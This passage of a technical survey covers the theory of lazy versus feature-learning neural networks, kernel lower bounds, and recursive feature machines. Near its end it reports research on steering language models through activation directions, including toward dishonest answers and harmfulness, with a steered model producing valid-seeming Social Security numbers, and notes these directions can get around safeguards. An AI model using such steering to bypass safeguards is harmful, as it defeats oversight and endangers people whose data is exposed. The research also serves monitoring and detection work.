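Researchers have often compared the two regimes on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Chizat and colleagues widened two standard image networks, VGG-11 and a ResNet, and trained each one both normally and with an output scale of 10 million. They compared the results with published accuracies for two methods that use fixed features.

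| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Hand-designed features | – | 82.3% |
| Random features | – | 84.2% |
| VGG-11, normal training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, normal training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The gap of about 30 points between linearized and normal training overstates the weakness of fixed kernels. The linearized networks could not fit even their training images, because many of their error patterns had tiny eigenvalues and shrank very slowly. Chizat and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Arora and colleagues, who avoided this problem with a specially designed network and reached 77.4 percent accuracy. Random features did even better, without the altered copies of training images that practitioners often add. Normal training beat random features by about six points, which is still substantial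 when the remaining error is only 9 or 10 percent.

*Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues, 2022) gives one theoretical reason why a fixed kernel can need so much data. The analysis assumes that inputs spread out in every direction of a high-dimensional space and that the number of examples is proportional to the dimension. Any two such inputs are almost at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero, and the kernel is almost linear over that narrow range. A large class of kernels, including the tangent kernels of fully connected networks, therefore predicts no better than linear regression, even when an infinitely wide random network generated the answers.

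Images are far less spread out than this. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, report an effective dimension of about 14 for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10. They also report that test error is proportional to P^(−β) for two simple kernels that closely resemble the tangent kernel of a fully connected network, where P is the number of training examples and β is about 0.4 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Halving the error therefore takes five to six times as many examples on MNIST and about a thousand times as many on CIFAR-10.

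### How far the kernel moves in ordinary training

In *Lazy vs hasty*, George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) tracked the tangent kernel of a ResNet while it learned CIFAR-10. They measured kernel alignment, which compares the kernel's table of similarities between examples with the table at the start of training. It equals 1 if the two tables are the same up to an overall factor. In normal training, the alignment fell steadily, and many units switched between active and inactive for the same inputs. With an output scale of 100, the alignment stayed close to 1, although training took 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200.

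The moving kernel also changed how much the network learned from correctly labeled images before it memorized wrong labels. When George and colleagues gave 15 percent of the training images wrong labels, both versions learned the correctly labeled images first and memorized the wrong labels later. The lazy version started memorizing when its average loss on the correctly labeled images was still 1.5, while the normal version started when that loss had fallen to about 1.25. The normal version also reached a lower loss on test images. In this experiment, letting the kernel move favored patterns that many examples share over the details of individual examples.

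Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied width and output scale to map the boundary between the lazy and feature training regimes. The regime depends on the output scale multiplied by √n, where n is the width. When this product is well above 1, the kernel barely changes, and when it is well below 1, the kernel changes by more than its original size. Widening a network at a fixed output scale therefore pushes it toward lazy training. The position of the boundary does not determine which regime gives better predictions.

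### When the fixed kernel wins

Geiger and colleagues found that the answer to that question depends on the network's design. They trained networks on 10,000 images, dividing the classes of each dataset into two groups.

| Network | Dataset | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST digits | Fixed kernel |
| Fully connected | Handwritten letters | Fixed kernel |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | Fixed kernel |
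| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Fixed kernel |
| Fully connected | MNIST reduced to 10 numbers per image | Feature learning |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Feature learning |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. For fully connected networks, the fixed kernel's advantage on CIFAR-10 held under both plain gradient descent and Adam. Geiger and colleagues report that a Google team later confirmed the contrast between fully connected and convolutional networks, and they regard its cause as unknown. The fixed kernel's advantage in fully connected networks counts against any general claim that feature learning improves predictions. However, the classes were sorted into two groups at random, and Geiger and colleagues suggest repeating the test with meaningful categories.

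For a convolutional network on MNIST, feature learning did better than a frozen kernel at every training-set size tested, and its lead grew with more data. The error fell as a power of the training-set size, n^(−β), with β about 1/3 for the frozen kernel and 1/2 for feature learning. Cutting the error to a tenth would therefore take about 1,000 times as many examples with the frozen kernel and 100 times as many with feature learning. These exponents come from one type of network on an easy dataset, but they agree with proofs that feature learning needs less data on certain tasks.

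Kernel methods can still match a network that has learned features. Geiger and colleagues report that an ordinary kernel method using the network's tangent kernel, frozen at the end of training, makes predictions about as accurate as the network's own. The kernel at the start of training lacks the information that training adds.

### The kernel account of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a specific task, starts with a kernel that already contains such information. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Malladi, Wettig and colleagues asked whether this kernel stays fixed during fine-tuning. A fixed kernel might explain why a model with more than a hundred million parameters can learn from a couple of dozen examples without overfitting.

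"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" says that training shows kernel behavior if it meets two conditions. At each step, the output must change by about the amount its gradient with respect to the weights predicts, and that gradient must stay close to its value before fine-tuning. The paper's argument that fine-tuning can meet these conditions relies on prompts. To classify a film review, one can add "It was" and a blank to the text, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The model learned to fill in blanks in pretraining, so its answers may already be nearly right. Small errors require only small changes to the weights, so the kernel hardly changes. The argument does not apply to a newly added output layer with random weights, because its errors start out large.

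The proof assumes that an infinitely wide pretrained model would solve the prompted task perfectly. It also needs a kernel for Adam, the usual optimizer. Early in training with a small learning rate, Adam moves every parameter by about the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues therefore replace the tangent kernel with

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′))

where x′ is the training example. Swapping the inputs can change the result, so they also use a symmetric version that takes signs on both sides.

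In experiments on 14 language tasks, the kernel performed well only with a meaningful prompt. When it did, it could often also describe the course of fine-tuning. The experiments followed up a 2022 study by Wei and colleagues, who used the starting kernels of pretrained image networks and came within six percentage points of fine-tuning on several recognition tasks.

These results are consistent with Yang and Hu's proof that pretraining is useless under a fixed kernel, because the proof concerns pretraining and these results concern fine-tuning. The fine-tuning kernel is only useful if pretraining has changed the features. After that, fine-tuning may only need to combine the new examples using a similarity measure the model already has. In that case the blending view is literally correct for the fine-tuning examples, but the similarity measure may reflect abstractions from pretraining.

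In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out that linear behavior was not universal even in the experiments of Malladi and colleagues. They encourage linear behavior by adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖², that pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values, and they prove a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearization. A stronger penalty keeps the weights closer to those values, but if it is too strong, the model learns the new task less well. The proof assumes squared error, and the bound loosens as training continues. The theorem shows how to make fine-tuning lazy by using the penalty to hold the weights in place, but it does not establish how lazy fine-tuning is without the penalty.

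Other work relies on the approximation in practice. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses it to design a version of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through small, low-rank changes to its weight matrices, and cites earlier experiments to support the approximation. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports its own check on LLaMA-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, and presents the result as support for a nearly constant kernel. That model is far larger than the ones for which the kernel account was first proposed, but a check on one model can't establish how the kernel behaves when the prompt is poor or the new task is far from anything in pretraining.

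## What learned features achieve that fixed kernels cannot

A network that starts from random weights has no pretrained kernel to rely on, unlike a model being fine-tuned. On some tasks, every kernel chosen in advance needs thousands of times more examples than the task requires in principle, and the simplest proof uses parities.

### The parity bound

Suppose each input has d entries, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A parity is the product of k chosen entries, such as x₂x₅x₉, so the other entries are irrelevant. The overall similarity of two inputs is a poor guide to whether their parities match, because flipping one chosen entry reverses the parity even though all the other entries stay the same.

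Any two different parities are orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero over all inputs. For example, x₁x₂ times x₁x₃ equals x₂x₃ because x₁² = 1, and x₂x₃ is +1 as often as −1.

*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) derives a limit on kernel methods from this fact. Suppose we choose the kernel K before seeing any labels. Given n training inputs, the kernel machine can output only linear combinations of the n functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ). The labels affect the weights in the combination, but the n functions are the same whichever parity generated the labels.

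The same combinations can be built from at most n functions u₁, …, uₙ that are orthogonal to one another and have an average square of 1. Write ⟨uⱼ, χ⟩ for the average product of uⱼ and a parity χ. By Pythagoras, the best combination has a squared error of

1 − Σⱼ ⟨uⱼ, χ⟩²

Now average this error over all C(d, k) parities with k factors, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from d. The parities are orthogonal directions of length 1, so the squared overlaps of a single uⱼ with all of them add up to at most its own squared length, which is 1. The total for all n functions is therefore at most n, which gives

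average squared error ≥ 1 − n / C(d, k)

Adding a constant b to the kernel machine does not help, because a constant is orthogonal to every parity.

For d = 100 and k = 3, there are 161,700 parities. Always answering 0 gives an error of 1, and a fixed kernel needs at least 80,850 examples to halve that error. Yet about 17 bits are enough to identify the parity, and each label provides up to one bit. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong parities, so after 30 examples the expected number left is about 0.00015.

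The bound holds for any way of setting the coefficients, and even for hand-picked training inputs, as long as the choice of inputs doesn't depend on the labels. Other algorithms benefit greatly from hand-picked inputs. Hsu cites one that learns sparse parities efficiently from a number of examples that grows only with k, log d and the required accuracy.

### Why a path kernel escapes the bound

The proof works only if the same n functions are used for every parity. A path kernel does not meet this condition because it depends on the labels, as seen in the two-weight model, so each parity has its own kernel and its own list of functions.

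With the right kernel, a single example is enough to learn a parity. Let K(x, x′) = χ(x)χ(x′), where χ is the target parity. This is a valid kernel with one feature. Given one training input x₁ with label y₁ = χ(x₁), the kernel predictor with coefficient y₁ outputs y₁χ(x₁)χ(x), which equals χ(x) for every x.

If a network reliably learns three-factor parities of 100 entries from far fewer than 80,850 examples, it can't be relying on a similarity measure it had before training.

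### What gradient descent provably learns

Orthogonality also makes the right kernel hard to find. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a guess containing two of the three correct entries has no correlation with the labels, just like a guess containing none of them, so a learner that relies on correlations can't detect a partly correct guess. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, finds a parity quickly if every label is correct. But researchers believe that with even a little noise in the labels, the number of computing steps must grow as d raised to a power proportional to k.

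*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) gets around this obstacle by changing the input distribution so that the relevant entries, and only those, are each correlated with the label. In half of the examples, all the entries are random. In the other half, the k relevant entries are all equal, and since k is odd, the label equals their shared value.

Daniely and Malach prove that one gradient step makes some hidden units respond to the sum of the relevant entries, which determines the parity. Further training then combines these units into an accurate classifier. A predictor built on a fixed list of features receives the same inputs, with the same hints, but cannot use the hints to build new features as the network does. Either the number of its features or the size of its weights must grow exponentially with k.

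The proof uses exact gradients, averaged over all possible inputs, so it does not show how many samples training needs. It also requires k to be at most about d^(1/10). Ignoring constants, this means that for a parity of three entries, the proof covers only inputs with at least 59,049 entries. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) adds that the proof does not show the error can become arbitrarily small. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that these inputs make some units good enough after the first step, so the result does not cover tasks in which features have to improve gradually.

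*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares two learning targets, the product z₁z₂z₃ and the "staircase" z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are unknown entries of a random input of length d. The staircase's lower-degree terms help reveal which entries matter. Any fixed-kernel method needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either target. A two-layer network with mean-field scaling can learn the staircase, but not the product, from a number of examples proportional to d.

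The difference comes from the gradients. If a hidden unit's weights start at zero, the gradient for the weight on zᵢ is proportional to the average of the target times zᵢ, which for the staircase is nonzero only for z₁. Once the first weight has grown, the unit's slope depends on z₁, so the gradient for the second weight includes the average of the target times z₁z₂, which the staircase's second term makes nonzero. The third weight then starts to grow in the same way. With the bare product, all three weights stay at zero. With z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the first weight grows, but the second and third can each start only after the other has.

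Abbe and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to d is enough only if the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new entry. This condition is also nearly sufficient. The exceptions include symmetric targets such as z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄, but they have probability zero if the coefficients are random. To prove near-sufficiency, Abbe and colleagues train the two layers one after the other and, in the main version of the proof, give each unit a polynomial response of degree 2^(8P), where P is the number of relevant entries. For three relevant entries, the degree is about 17 million. Simple staircases need only a suitable smooth response.

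In a follow-up paper, *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) define a target's leap as the largest number of new entries that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that a network that sees each example once needs about d^(L−1) examples for a leap L of at least 2, and about d for a leap of 1. The number of examples a fixed kernel needs depends on the target's degree, whatever its leap.

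| Target | Leap | Examples for a fixed kernel | Examples for a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | d⁴ | d |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | d⁴ | d |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | d⁴ | d³ |

These counts ignore constants and logarithms. Learning features reduces the count by only a factor of d when the target is the product alone, but by a factor of d³ when the target also includes the term z₁z₂ as an intermediate step.

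Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs, a restricted set of targets and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. For ±1 inputs, they rely on experiments and matching lower bounds. In one experiment with d = 100, the target had terms with 1, 5, 9 and 14 factors. The network learned them one by one, with long plateaus in the test error followed by sudden drops.

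Other results cover targets that depend on only a few weighted sums of the input entries, called directions. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, study polynomials of degree p in d input dimensions that depend on r directions. Gradient descent can find the directions from about d²r examples, while a fixed kernel needs at least d^p. For degree 4 and two directions in 100 dimensions, that is 20,000 examples against 100 million, ignoring constants. The guarantee assumes that every relevant direction can be recovered from the polynomial's average curvature, which excludes a bare product of four input entries. A network that has learned the directions can reuse them for a different polynomial. Yang and Hu showed that fixed kernels cannot get this kind of benefit from pretraining.

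*Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues, 2021) analyzes four clouds of points at the corners of a square, where opposite corners share a label and the other dimensions contain only noise. A network with four hidden units gets close to the lowest possible error with a number of examples proportional to the dimension D. Kernel methods need on the order of D² examples just to beat guessing, unless the clouds are very far apart. The analysis uses methods from physics and is not a formal proof.

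### Parities, smooth waves and sawtooths

In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) tested parities without hints. They trained two-layer networks of 512 units with Adam and compared them with a tangent kernel on the same examples. The table also includes the lowest average error that Hsu's formula allows for any fixed kernel.

| Entries d | Factors k | Examples | Lower bound for fixed kernels | Tangent kernel's error | Network's error |
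|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.0056 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

The bound is an average over parities, but neither the tangent kernel nor the network's random starting weights favor any particular entries, so the kernel and the network should each do equally well on every parity of the same size. In five of the six rows, the network's error is far below what any fixed kernel could achieve. In the other row, there are more examples than parities, so the bound is zero.

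The networks also needed fewer examples than the leap conjecture predicts for a single pass through the data. With 30 entries and four factors, 5,000 examples were enough, while the conjectured scaling of d³ gives 27,000. These networks reused their examples many times, and Abbe and colleagues expect reuse to lower the requirement, perhaps to about d^(L/2), which is 900 here.

On smooth targets, the kernel did about as well as the network or better. Ganguli and Constantinescu fitted cosine waves with up to five half-periods. With 5,000 examples, the kernel's error was about 10⁻¹¹ and the network's about 10⁻⁷.

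They explain the contrast by comparing two measures of the target's complexity. The first, from the tangent kernel, rises with the square of the target's frequency, however deep the underlying network is. The second is the size of the smallest network that can produce the target. The two measures differ most for a sawtooth wave made by folding the interval from 0 to 1 in half L times. The wave has 2^(L−1) peaks, but a network with L layers of two units each can produce it exactly.

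According to their theorem, the tangent kernel needs on the order of 4^L examples, while the best possible method for networks of this size needs between L³ and L⁴. The 4^L figure is probably too high, because standard rates for kernel regression suggest that a few examples per peak are enough, or about 2^L in total. That is still exponential, but ignoring constants, it would exceed L⁴ only for L above 16 instead of above 4.

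Gradient descent did not find the sawtooth. For L of about 5 or more, every training run stalled at an error of about 1/12, which is the error from always predicting the average. The sawtooth theorem therefore describes how much data a network of the right form would need, but does not show that training can find that network.

### An advantage under every input distribution

These guarantees all assume a particular distribution of inputs, and the one used by Daniely and Malach was designed to help the network learn. In 2026, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro asked whether learned features keep their advantage when the learner must succeed on every distribution. They measured fixed features by dimension complexity, the smallest number of features needed for a weighted sum to give the right sign on every input, for every rule in a class.

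*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) describes a class of rules whose inputs have m blocks of m² bits. Each block has a hidden checklist that requires some bits to be 1 and others to be 0, and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies its checklist. The dimension complexity of this class is at least 2^(cm) for some constant c. An algorithm that uses only estimated averages over the data can learn the class much faster on any distribution, but that algorithm is not a neural network.

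Barzilai (2026) proved in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that a two-layer network can learn the same rules on any distribution. Training starts with one step on the hidden layer that uses only the signs of the gradients and adds random noise to the units' biases. The hidden layer then stays fixed while the output layer is trained.

Because of the noise, a few units respond only to a small group of positive examples. The step makes each of these units count how many bit values in its block of the input never occurred in its group. If every example in the group satisfied that block's checklist, none contained a violation, so the unit counts every possible violation. It may also count some irrelevant bit values that happened not to occur in the group. The output layer combines many such counts to test whether a block satisfies its checklist. Each feature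 comes from particular training examples but keeps only what those examples had in common.

For a fixed error ε, the training time is at most exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))), and any polynomial in this bound grows more slowly than the 2^(cm) features that a fixed map needs. However, the bound grows faster than any polynomial in the input size, m³. The network's wiring also reflects the division into blocks.

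Barzilai's theorem settles the question for natural networks and gradient methods. *VALG* (2026), which describes an AI system for research in machine-learning theory, contains a more specific version of the question, about fully connected networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Barzilai's theorem does not exactly fit that version because it uses block wiring and a noisy sign step.

Learned features do not help with every rule. Barzilai notes that researchers strongly believe standard gradient training can't efficiently learn parities that may involve any number of the d entries. For these parities, networks would need much the same exponential resources as fixed features.

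### Changing the kernel and aligning it with the task

Feature learning requires the tangent kernel to change, but the change does not necessarily improve it. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) distinguish the strength of feature learning (how far the representation moves) from the quality of the features. They measure quality by how much lower the network's test error is than that of its starting tangent kernel.

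Researchers trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain no rule to learn, so a good measure of feature quality should distinguish the two cases. The change in the tangent kernel did not distinguish them for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For staircase targets, the change was larger with true labels when there were about 3,000 or more examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and left the test error largely unaffected. Measures based on the last hidden layer also failed to distinguish the two cases. With 20,000 examples of a staircase-type target, the test error was 2 × 10⁻⁷ with true labels and 6.4 with shuffled ones.

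This result does not weaken the parity bound, which makes a label-dependent kernel necessary for some tasks but doesn't make it sufficient for any. A more relevant quantity is kernel-task alignment, which measures how closely the kernel's similarities match the agreement between labels. For labels of ±1, a common definition is

A = average of K(x, x′) y(x) y(x′) / √(average of K(x, x′)²)

where the averages run over pairs of inputs. The kernel χ(x)χ(x′) has an alignment of 1 with the parity χ and 0 with every other parity. If training moved the kernel from x·x′ to the product for the wrong three entries, the kernel would change just as much as if it had moved to the right one, but it would be useless for the task. Alignment also has to be measured on new inputs, since a network that memorizes shuffled labels can align its kernel with them on the training set.

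How much feature learning can help depends on how well the starting kernel suits the task. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, analyze a simplified model of training. Under lazy training, which keeps features fixed, the loss falls as t^(−β) with training time t when neither model size nor noise is the limit. A small β means the starting kernel suits the task poorly. Feature learning improves the exponent to 2β/(1 + β) on hard tasks, where β is below 1, but leaves it unchanged on easy tasks, where β is above 1. For β = 0.5, cutting the loss to a tenth takes 100 times as much training with fixed features and about 32 times as much with learned ones. Experiments with nonlinear networks, including convolutional networks on images, supported this division between hard and easy tasks.

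In this model, training only reweights features available at the start. That fits Domingos's claim that gradient descent selects features, but the selection still changes how fast the network learns.

Learned features can also be worse than the ones a network starts with. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) offers an explanation for why the fixed kernel outperforms fully connected networks on images. Slightly stretching or bending a picture rarely changes what it shows, so a good representation should change little under such deformations. Training made fully connected networks more sensitive to them and convolutional networks less sensitive. Networks with lower sensitivity tended to classify images more accurately.

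## Kernel machines that learn features

A kernel machine can learn features without a neural network. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022; later version in *Science*, 2024) presented an algorithm that does this, called the recursive feature machine. Each of its predictions is a weighted sum over stored training examples, so we can use it to test whether a predictor of this kind has to generalize by overall resemblance.

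### Learning which directions matter

The algorithm starts from a fitted predictor f and its gradient ∇f(x), the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes. (The tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the weights instead.) The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, combines these gradients over the n training inputs:

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

For any direction z of length 1, zᵀ·AGOP·z is the average squared rate at which the output changes along z. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the directions that most affect the output.

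The kernel contains a matrix M that stretches or shrinks distances along different directions. The Gaussian version is

K_M(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′) / L)

where L sets the width. M starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Fit kernel regression with the current M and no ridge penalty, which gives a predictor f.
2. Compute the AGOP of f at the training inputs.
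3. Replace M with AGOPˢ, where the power s is often 1/2.

The bound on fixed kernels does not apply because M depends on the labels. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on inputs with 50 entries, where the label was the parity of a subset of the entries. The algorithm found that subset from about half as many examples as any fixed kernel would need to halve its error.

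### An example with two inputs

Suppose the training inputs are the four corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each answer equals the first coordinate. Set L = 4 and s = 1/2. By symmetry, M stays diagonal, with a weight m₁ on the first coordinate and m₂ on the second. Working out the gradients at the corners gives the effect of one update:

m₁ ← m₁ / (e^(m₁) − 1) and m₂ ← m₂ / (e^(m₂) + 1)

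| Updates | Weight m₁ | Weight m₂ | Prediction at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.0004 | 0.999 |

The correct answer at (1, 3) is 1. The original kernel machine predicts 0.28 because its output falls toward zero with distance from the stored points in every direction, including the irrelevant one. Each update roughly halves the weight on the second coordinate, until that coordinate no longer affects the prediction and the machine treats (1, 3) like (1, 1). The machine fits the four training examples exactly throughout.

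The machine has learned which coordinate matters, but it still blends stored answers along that coordinate and hasn't learned that the answer equals it. At (3, 1), its prediction rises only from 0.55 to 0.875, although the answer is 3.

### The exact solution for linear predictors

*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that the AGOP of a poor early fit can still be informative when the target depends on only a few directions. Even if the first fit captures little more than the simplest part of the target, its AGOP already identifies those directions, and one update amplifies them.

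Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, worked out every step for linear predictors. They assume inputs that spread evenly in all directions and answers that depend on a few of those directions, plus noise. Let μ be the squared strength of a direction's effect on the answers, b the machine's weight on that direction, λ the ridge penalty and ε a small constant that keeps weights above zero. With unlimited data, each update changes b to

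[ε + μ · (b² / (b² + λ))²]^(1/4)

For λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, a direction with μ = 1 keeps a weight of about 0.95. An irrelevant direction has μ = 0, so its weight falls from 1 to 0.1 in the first update and stays there. The first update thus separates the relevant directions from the rest, and later updates adjust only the weights of the relevant directions.

With n examples in d dimensions, the error in the learned matrix is of order √(d/n) and does not build up across updates, even though every update reuses the same data. Cheng and colleagues also show that the process converges to the predictor that minimizes squared error plus a penalty for depending on many directions. The algorithm is a version of iteratively reweighted least squares, an older statistical method. This analysis explains how the machine selects directions, but it covers linear predictors, which can't learn a parity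 or modular arithmetic.

### Whether neural networks use the same matrix

A network layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. The squared distance between two inputs h and h′ is then (h − h′)ᵀWᵀW(h − h′), so WᵀW plays the same role in the layer as M in the kernel. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured that training makes WᵀW proportional to the AGOP computed with respect to the layer's input, which they called the Neural Feature Ansatz. Later versions allow WᵀW to be proportional to a power of the AGOP.

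Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie. The correlation between the two matrices in the first layer ranged from 0.970 to 0.998. On 121 classification tasks with tabular data, they trained networks with five hidden layers and found median correlations above 0.85. In these tests, they started the first layer's weights near zero to limit the influence of the random starting values. The match was closer with small starting weights and in narrower networks, where feature learning is stronger.

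The AGOP also revealed features that the network should not have used. A network that detected lipstick with 91 percent accuracy relied on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person lowered its accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27. A learned feature can therefore be a shortcut that happens to predict the label in the training data.

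The recursive feature machine averaged 85.4 percent accuracy on the 121 tabular tasks, compared with 83.8 percent for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.4 percent for a neural network. The kernel method therefore accounted for 4.4 points of its 6-point lead over the network, and feature learning added the other 1.6.

#### Exceptions to the ansatz

The proofs of the ansatz cover special cases, such as training on a single example or training one layer at a time. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved it for linear networks with L layers, but with the power 1/L, which depends on depth. They also give a two-unit network for which no power works. Its output is the sum of the positive parts of x₁ and x₂, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. Both inputs are positive in a quarter of cases, so the AGOP has nonzero off-diagonal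 entries, and no power removes them. The cosine similarity between the identity and the square root of this AGOP is still 0.97, so a high similarity score can't establish that the two matrices are proportional.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived a rival formula from the condition that training has converged. It requires weight decay, a penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² on the size of the weights. At convergence, the slope of the penalized loss is zero:

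λW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Here hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, and gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives the Features at Convergence Theorem:

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (Wᵀgᵢ)hᵢᵀ

The condition also implies that W is a sum over training examples. This is a literal version of Domingos's claim that the weights superpose the examples, except that the sum uses the network's representation of each example at that layer.

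In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this formula generally matched the final weights better than the AGOP did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a case in which the ansatz does poorly. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, only x₁ and x₂ affect the output, so they dominate the AGOP. But the network needs larger weights on x₃ and x₄ to compute the bigger term on the rare inputs where it matters. The AGOP's similarity to WᵀW was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the new formula.

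The theorem is also limited as an account of feature learning, because its formula matches the weights poorly for most of training and, at convergence, holds whether or not the network generalizes. In practice, the two formulas often lead to similar features. A recursive feature machine averaged 85.2 percent on the tabular tasks with the new formula and 85.1 percent with the AGOP. The ansatz is best treated as a good approximation with known exceptions.

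#### Several layers of learned distances

An ordinary recursive feature machine learns only one linear transformation of its inputs. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) stacked many such steps and placed an untrained random layer after each one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training images of the same class ended up at almost the same point, with the classes evenly spread apart. Deep networks show the same pattern, called neural collapse, late in training. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) steps caused all of the collapse within classes, and the random layers worked against it. So repeated kernel fits can discard nearly everything about a training image except its class, though collapse on training images does not guarantee correct answers on new ones.

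### Finding concepts inside language models

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use these machines to detect concepts in the internal states of large language models and to steer the models. They collect prompts labeled by whether a concept, such as harmfulness, is present. They then record the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer, and train a recursive feature machine on them. The top eigenvectors of the AGOP serve as concept directions. A final predictor detects the concept in a new text by combining the text's positions along these directions at every layer. The researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of each layer's concept direction to that layer's activations as the model generates text. The method can work with as few as 64 labeled prompts.

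The table gives percent accuracy on three tests related to hallucination (false statements by a language model). The task in HaluEval and FAVA is to detect whether a text contains a hallucination, and the task in HaluEval-Wild is to classify a user's risky question as one of six types. The first four methods use the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

| Method | HaluEval | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
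|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machines, all layers | 93.8 | 68.4 | 64.5 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5 | 61.4 | 66.7 |
| Recursive feature machine, best layer | 91.6 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Asking Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 | 54.3 | 39.9 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 65.2 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

Detectors that used Llama's activations worked far better than prompting Llama, although the detectors had labeled training examples and the prompted models did not. The advantage over linear methods was small. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, results varied by about 3 to 9 points between random splits, more than most of the gaps between detectors.

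Steering provides a different kind of evidence, because it shows that the concept directions affect the model's behavior and don't only correlate with the labels. Beaglehole and colleagues steered models toward Shakespearean English, particular programming languages and dishonest answers, and could combine several concepts at once. Steering toward harmfulness made a model produce Social Security numbers that online verification services accepted as valid. The team concludes in UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* that models "know more than they express in responses". People can use the same concept directions to monitor a model or to get around its safeguards.

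### Grokking modular arithmetic

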